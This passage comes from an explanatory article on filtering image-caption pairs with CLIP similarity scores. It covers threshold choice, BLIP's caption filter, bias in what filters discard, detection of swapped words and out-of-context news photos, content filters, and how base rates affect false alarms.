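| Among that 30%, and similar to ImageNet photos | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 60.8% | 66.3% |

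Every filter gave better results than using the whole pool. Random subsets never did, so the gain comes from which pairs the filters keep. The filter in the last row selects images similar to ImageNet's, which partly explains its ImageNet result, but it also has the highest average over all 38 tests. LAION's rule was best for search.

When Gadre and colleagues filtered by cosine alone and varied the threshold, keeping about 30% of the pool worked best. A stricter filter leaves better pairs but fewer of them, and these effects balanced at 30%, so the result doesn't mean that the other 70% of captions were wrong. In the smallest experiment, which started with 12.8 million pairs, adding the ImageNet condition to the cosine filter made the model worse.

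The threshold that keeps 30% of the data is 0.281 with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 0.243 with its ViT-L/14, so a threshold copied from one model to the other would keep a very different share. *ReSpec* (2025) calls filtering by a score threshold common practice and mentions a video collection that keeps a clip if its best frame has a cosine of at least 0.26 with the text. According to Buchanan and colleagues, LAION's collections are still the most common training data for open versions of CLIP, so the errors of one small OpenAI model have influenced many later ones.

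CLIP responds to writing in images, so a picture that shows only the words of its caption can get a high cosine similarity. *T-MARS* (2023) describes an earlier filter that removes images whose visible text overlaps with the caption, but this requires reading the text, and software often misreads text in web images. *T-MARS* masks the text instead, which only requires finding it and takes about a tenth as much computation.

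### BLIP's caption filter

BLIP's developers filtered captions with the matching head instead of cosine similarity. In their procedure, *CapFilt*, one copy of BLIP writes new captions and another filters captions. Both copies are first fine-tuned on COCO. The filter discards any caption that its matching head classifies as not matching the image, and a new model trains on the remaining image-caption pairs.

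Li and colleagues compared two ways of writing the captions. *Beam search* looks for the most probable caption, while *nucleus sampling* picks each word at random from the more probable ones. They also tried a version in which the captioner and the filter shared most of their parameters. The last column shows how often the newly trained model, after further training on COCO, ranked a correct caption first:

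| Captions | Share the filter rejected | Correct caption first on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Web texts only, no filter | – | 78.4% |
| Beam search | 19% | 79.6% |
| Nucleus sampling | 25% | 80.6% |
| Nucleus sampling, shared parameters | 8% | 79.8% |

The filter rejected the most captions in the run that produced the best model. Li and colleagues think that sampled captions are more varied and so teach the model more, even if more of them are wrong.

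The share of captions rejected fell from 25% to 8% when the captioner and filter shared parameters. The captions probably didn't get better, since the resulting model was worse. More likely, the filter missed the captioner's errors because it was prone to the same ones. Checking a model's output with a closely related model may therefore miss errors. None of these percentages is an error rate, because nobody checked how many of the rejected captions were wrong.

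### Which images does a filter discard?

Hong and colleagues applied DataComp's 30% rule to 12.8 million pairs and compared how often different kinds of pairs passed. In a sample of 100,000, 35.5% of the pairs had English texts, and 48% of those passed. If 30% of the sample passed overall, only about 20% of the non-English pairs did, and the English share rose to about 57% after filtering. This is unsurprising because OpenAI trained CLIP on English, but it means the filter doesn't select only for how well a text fits its image.

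Filtering also removed a larger share of images of some groups of people than of others. Among 11,000 images in which Amazon's face-recognition software found exactly one face, the software labelled 42% more faces as male than as female before filtering, and 64% more after. Texts with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the filter much less often than texts with other identity words. Hong and colleagues use the term *exclusion amplification* for cases where filtering disproportionately removes a group that was already rare.

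These comparisons can't separate bias in CLIP from real differences in caption quality. Stock photo sites had by far the highest pass rate of any type of website, but their business depends on search, so they could just be describing their pictures well. The labels for gender and age are also a program's guesses. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English texts, the gap between Western and non-Western countries shrank, although it didn't disappear everywhere. Measuring bias properly would require checking by hand which of the rejected captions were correct and comparing that error rate across groups.

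### One wrong word

Mismatch detection is easier to measure on captions with known errors. The FOIL dataset replaces one noun in a COCO caption with a similar one, for example "motorcycle" with "bicycle". Hessel and colleagues paired a correct caption with an altered one for each of 32,000 images, and CLIPScore was higher for the correct caption 87.2% of the time. RefCLIPScore reached 92.6% with four reference captions. People are about 92% accurate at the harder task of judging captions one at a time.

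CLIPScore does less well on that harder task. Nam, Im and colleagues (2024), in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, report an *average precision* of 0.707 for ViT-B/32 and 0.763 for the larger ViT-H/14. Average precision is calculated by sorting all captions from most to least suspicious, finding the share of foils among the captions up to and including each foil, and averaging these shares. If half of the captions are foils, guessing gives about 0.5.

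A hypothetical example shows how the same scores can work well for comparing two captions of one image but poorly for judging a single caption. Suppose foils score 0.025 lower than correct captions on average, and both have a standard deviation of 0.026. Most of this spread comes from differences between images, because some images score higher than others with any caption. Comparing two captions of the same image removes that variation, leaving a standard deviation of about 0.016 for each caption. The correct caption then scores higher 87% of the time. But a correct caption for one image outscores a foil for another only 75% of the time, and the best single threshold classifies only 68% of captions correctly. Subtracting each image's baseline score would recover part of the lost accuracy.

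Nam and colleagues also try to find the wrong word. Their method looks at the attention weights in the last three layers of CLIP's text encoder, which control how much each word contributes to the text embedding. For each weight, it computes how the cosine would change if the weight increased slightly, and multiplies this by the weight itself. Averaging the results gives each word an *attribution*, which is negative if the word pulls the score down. The method flags words with an attribution below a small negative threshold, and combines them into one score for the caption:

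F-CLIPScore = (1 − cos(image, text)) × (sum of the flagged words' attributions)

A caption without flagged words gets a score of 0. If the cosine is 0.25 and two flagged words have attributions of −0.0004 and −0.0002, the score is (1 − 0.25) × (−0.0006) = −0.00045. A lower cosine would make the score more negative.

| Test | Model | CLIPScore, average precision | F-CLIPScore, average precision | Wrong word located |
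|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL | ViT-B/32 | 0.707 | 0.714 | 73.2% |
| FOIL | ViT-H/14 | 0.763 | 0.806 | 83.6% |
| nocaps-FOIL, with more varied objects | ViT-B/32 | 0.692 | 0.690 | 60.3% |
| nocaps-FOIL | ViT-H/14 | 0.722 | 0.794 | 71.6% |
| HAT, 400 machine-written captions | ViT-B/32 | 0.385 | 0.355 | 19.3% |
| HAT | ViT-H/14 | – | 0.360 | 34.8% |

The method works well for swapped nouns, especially with the larger model, and is nearly as fast as CLIPScore. The simpler approach of deleting each word in turn and checking how the score changes was about ten times slower and located fewer wrong words. But Nam and colleagues chose their settings partly on FOIL's training data. On HAT, where real captioning programs made the mistakes, F-CLIPScore was worse than plain CLIPScore at identifying wrong captions. This is a serious limitation because those are the mistakes people mostly want to find.

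The last column also doesn't measure false alarms, because the FOIL tests always take the word with the lowest attribution as the answer, even in a correct caption. False alarms are counted in the test on Rich-HF, a collection of prompts and generated images in which people marked the prompt words that didn't match the image. With the larger model and the usual threshold, 49% of the flagged words were mismatched, and the method found 23% of all mismatched words. A looser threshold found 52% of them, but then only 37% of the flagged words were mismatched. The method missed more than nine out of ten mismatched numbers, as expected given CLIP's difficulty with counting.

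All these captions contain a replaced or mistaken word. The half-truths described earlier are harder still, because the false detail often raises the score.

### Real photos with a false story

A common form of misinformation is an unaltered photo with a caption about a different event. The caption may be accurate about that event. CLIP easily detects such pairs when the photo and caption were matched at random. In *NewsCLIPpings* (Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach, 2021), CLIP picked the true photo for a news caption over four random news photos 97.39% of the time.

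People who want to mislead don't choose photos at random, so Luo and colleagues built a harder collection from the archives of four British and American news outlets. For each caption, a program looked for a convincing wrong photo in one of four ways:

- the photo with the highest CLIP similarity to the caption
- the photo whose own caption is most similar to this one
- a photo of the same person in a different context
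- a photo of a similar place from a different event.

For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, the search for a similar place found a photo of a highway in Chile that an earthquake had destroyed. The two photos always had to be at least 30 days apart, and their captions couldn't share any names, except in the search for the same person.

The program then selected pairs so that CLIP's cosine was higher for the true photo in exactly half of the cases, and at least as high for the wrong photo in the other half.

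Even without this last step, searching for similar photos would make a similarity detector much weaker. Suppose random photos have an average cosine of 0.15 with a caption and a standard deviation of 0.03. A threshold of 0.28 would accept only about one random photo in 130,000. But if someone searches 100,000 photos and takes the one with the highest cosine, that photo will score about 0.28 on average, so the detector will accept roughly half of the photos found this way. Because the search selects photos for their high scores, a detector needs other information to reject them, such as who the person is or when someone first published the picture.

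Luo and colleagues tested whether further training could teach CLIP to use other clues in the images and texts. The table gives results for an equal mix of the four kinds of mismatch:

| Judge | True pairs accepted | False pairs caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained on the mix | 70.1% | 50.4% | 60.2% |
| CLIP, trained on all available examples | 75.7% | 56.5% | 66.1% |
| Crowd workers, on 200 of the pairs | 96.2% | 35.0% | 65.6% |

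Another CLIP model, with a ResNet-101 image network, also reached 66% after training on the mix. This model was not used to choose the wrong photos, so the pairs are hard for CLIP models in general, not just the one used to select them.

People were no more accurate overall, but they made different mistakes. They believed most pairs, including 65% of the false ones. Luo and colleagues had told them not to use a search engine. When workers said a search would have helped, they judged the pair correctly 59% of the time, compared with 76% otherwise. The information needed to spot a false pair is often in neither the photo nor the caption, so a better similarity score can't supply it.

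### Filters for unwanted content

A content filter checks whether an image shows anything from a list of unwanted concepts. The simplest design stores one embedding for each concept, computed from a phrase or from example images, and flags a new image if its cosine similarity to any of them exceeds that concept's threshold. Each concept needs its own threshold because some texts score higher than others with every image. Another design trains a small classifier on the embeddings of labelled images.

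The filter wrongly flags more harmless images as the list of concepts grows. If each of 20 concepts wrongly flags 1% of harmless images, independently of the others, the filter flags about 18% of harmless images. In practice the false alarms would overlap, so the total would be lower.

*LAION-400M* compared CLIP embeddings to remove illegal content. For LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues tagged sexual content with a classifier built on CLIP embeddings, which flagged 3% of the images. They left most decisions about removal to users and warned them that the tags were too unreliable to make the data safe. Gadre and colleagues trained a classifier on LAION's examples, added a separate program for offensive text, and removed about 19% of their image-text pairs. Neither figure is an error rate, and the sixfold difference could come from the text program, the thresholds or the web pages.

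The unwanted content left in a cleaned dataset gives some idea of how much the filtering missed. In about 400,000 pairs from DataComp's cleaned pool, Hong and colleagues found 4,104 from websites that an internet company had classified as pornographic, violent or extremist. They read the texts and judged 211 sexually explicit. They didn't look at the images, so the true number of misses is probably higher.

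The 30% rule on the cosine then removed 200 of the 211. It isn't a safety filter, though, because an explicit caption that accurately describes an explicit image should get a high score.

A score with an unknown error rate is not enough to screen for the most serious material. LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse, some of which LAION's classifier had not tagged. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), LAION later removed 2,236 links by comparing its data with lists of *hashes*, digital fingerprints of known illegal files and addresses. Hash matching needs no similarity threshold, but it finds only material that someone has already reported.

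### When mismatches are rare

A detector that looks accurate in a test can still produce mostly false alarms. Take 100,000 pairs, of which 1% are mismatched, and a detector that catches 90% of the mismatches and wrongly flags 10% of the correct pairs:

| | Mismatched | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,900 | 10,800 |
| Accepted | 100 | 89,100 | 89,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

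Only 900 of the 10,800 alarms, or 8.3%, are right. If p is the share of mismatched pairs, R the share of them that the detector catches and F the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = p·R / (p·R + (1 − p)·F)

On a test set with equal numbers of matched and mismatched pairs, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If 10% of pairs were mismatched, half of its alarms would be correct. If only 1% were mismatched, the detector would need a false alarm rate of 0.9% for half of its alarms to be correct.

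Whether a precision of 8.3% is acceptable depends on how the flagged pairs are used. Removing them from a training set would discard a tenth of the correct pairs and reduce the share of mismatches from 1% to 0.11%, which may be acceptable. A website that publicly labelled the flagged posts as misleading would be wrong eleven times out of twelve.

The news detector would do worse. The better of the two trained CLIP models in the table flagged 56.5% of the false pairs and 24.3% of the true ones. If 1% of news photos had a false caption, about 2% of the photos it flagged would have one. For the crowd workers, who had almost the same overall accuracy, the figure would be 8.5%, because they flagged far fewer true pairs.

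### Choosing and checking a threshold

Published thresholds and error rates are based on other people's images, so a developer has to measure both again on a sample of real pairs from the intended use, labelled by people as matched or mismatched. If mismatches are rare, the sample has to be large. A random sample of 2,000 pairs with a 1% mismatch rate will contain about 20 mismatches. If the detector catches 18 of them, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

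Labelling only low-scoring pairs would make the detector look better than it is, because the mismatches it misses are the ones with high scores. Most mismatches have low scores, so a developer can save work by labelling one in ten of the low-scoring pairs and one in a hundred of the high-scoring ones, then counting each high-scoring pair ten times as heavily.

The sample also needs hard negatives, such as partly correct captions and the highest-scoring wrong caption for each image. Using only random wrong captions would give a result like CLIP's 97% on random news photos. Error rates on the hard negatives should be reported separately, since nobody knows how often such captions will turn up in use.

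Plotting separate histograms of the scores for matched and mismatched pairs shows how much the two sets of scores overlap. Two peaks in the histogram for matched pairs suggest that the data contain two kinds of input, such as photos and drawings, which may need separate thresholds.

The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If a stricter setting in the base-rate example caught only 60% of the mismatches but had a false alarm rate of 1%, it would miss 300 more mismatches and raise 8,910 fewer false alarms. The original setting is better only if missing a mismatch is at least 30 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the goal is instead to keep one error rate below a limit, a conformal method can replace this calculation. With either approach, the developer should measure the final error rates on labelled pairs that were not used to choose the threshold.

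The developer should break down those rates by language, type of image, length of text and any groups of people the detector might treat differently. Rates for small groups are uncertain, because a group with no errors in 30 labelled pairs could still have a true error rate of about 10%. The developer should also test the threshold on inputs deliberately chosen to differ from those used to set it. For example, if drawings might arrive later, the developer can leave them out when choosing the threshold and then check how well it works on them.

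A person or a stronger model, such as one that computes VQAScore, can recheck pairs near the threshold. In the base-rate example, if a second model checks all 10,800 flagged pairs and confirms 90% of the real mismatches and 5% of the false alarms, 810 real mismatches and 495 false alarms remain. About 62% of the remaining flagged pairs are then real mismatches, and the second model, which takes more compute, has run on only about a tenth of all pairs. It can't catch the 100 mismatches that the first model accepted, because it checks only flagged pairs. The result will be worse if the second model tends to make the same mistakes as the first, as BLIP's filter did when it shared parameters with the captioner.

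After launch, a sudden change in the share of flagged pairs is an easy-to-track sign that the inputs have changed. It doesn't show whether the detector has become more or less accurate, so someone still has to label a fresh random sample from time to time, including pairs the detector accepted. A new encoder version needs a new threshold immediately, even if the inputs are the same.
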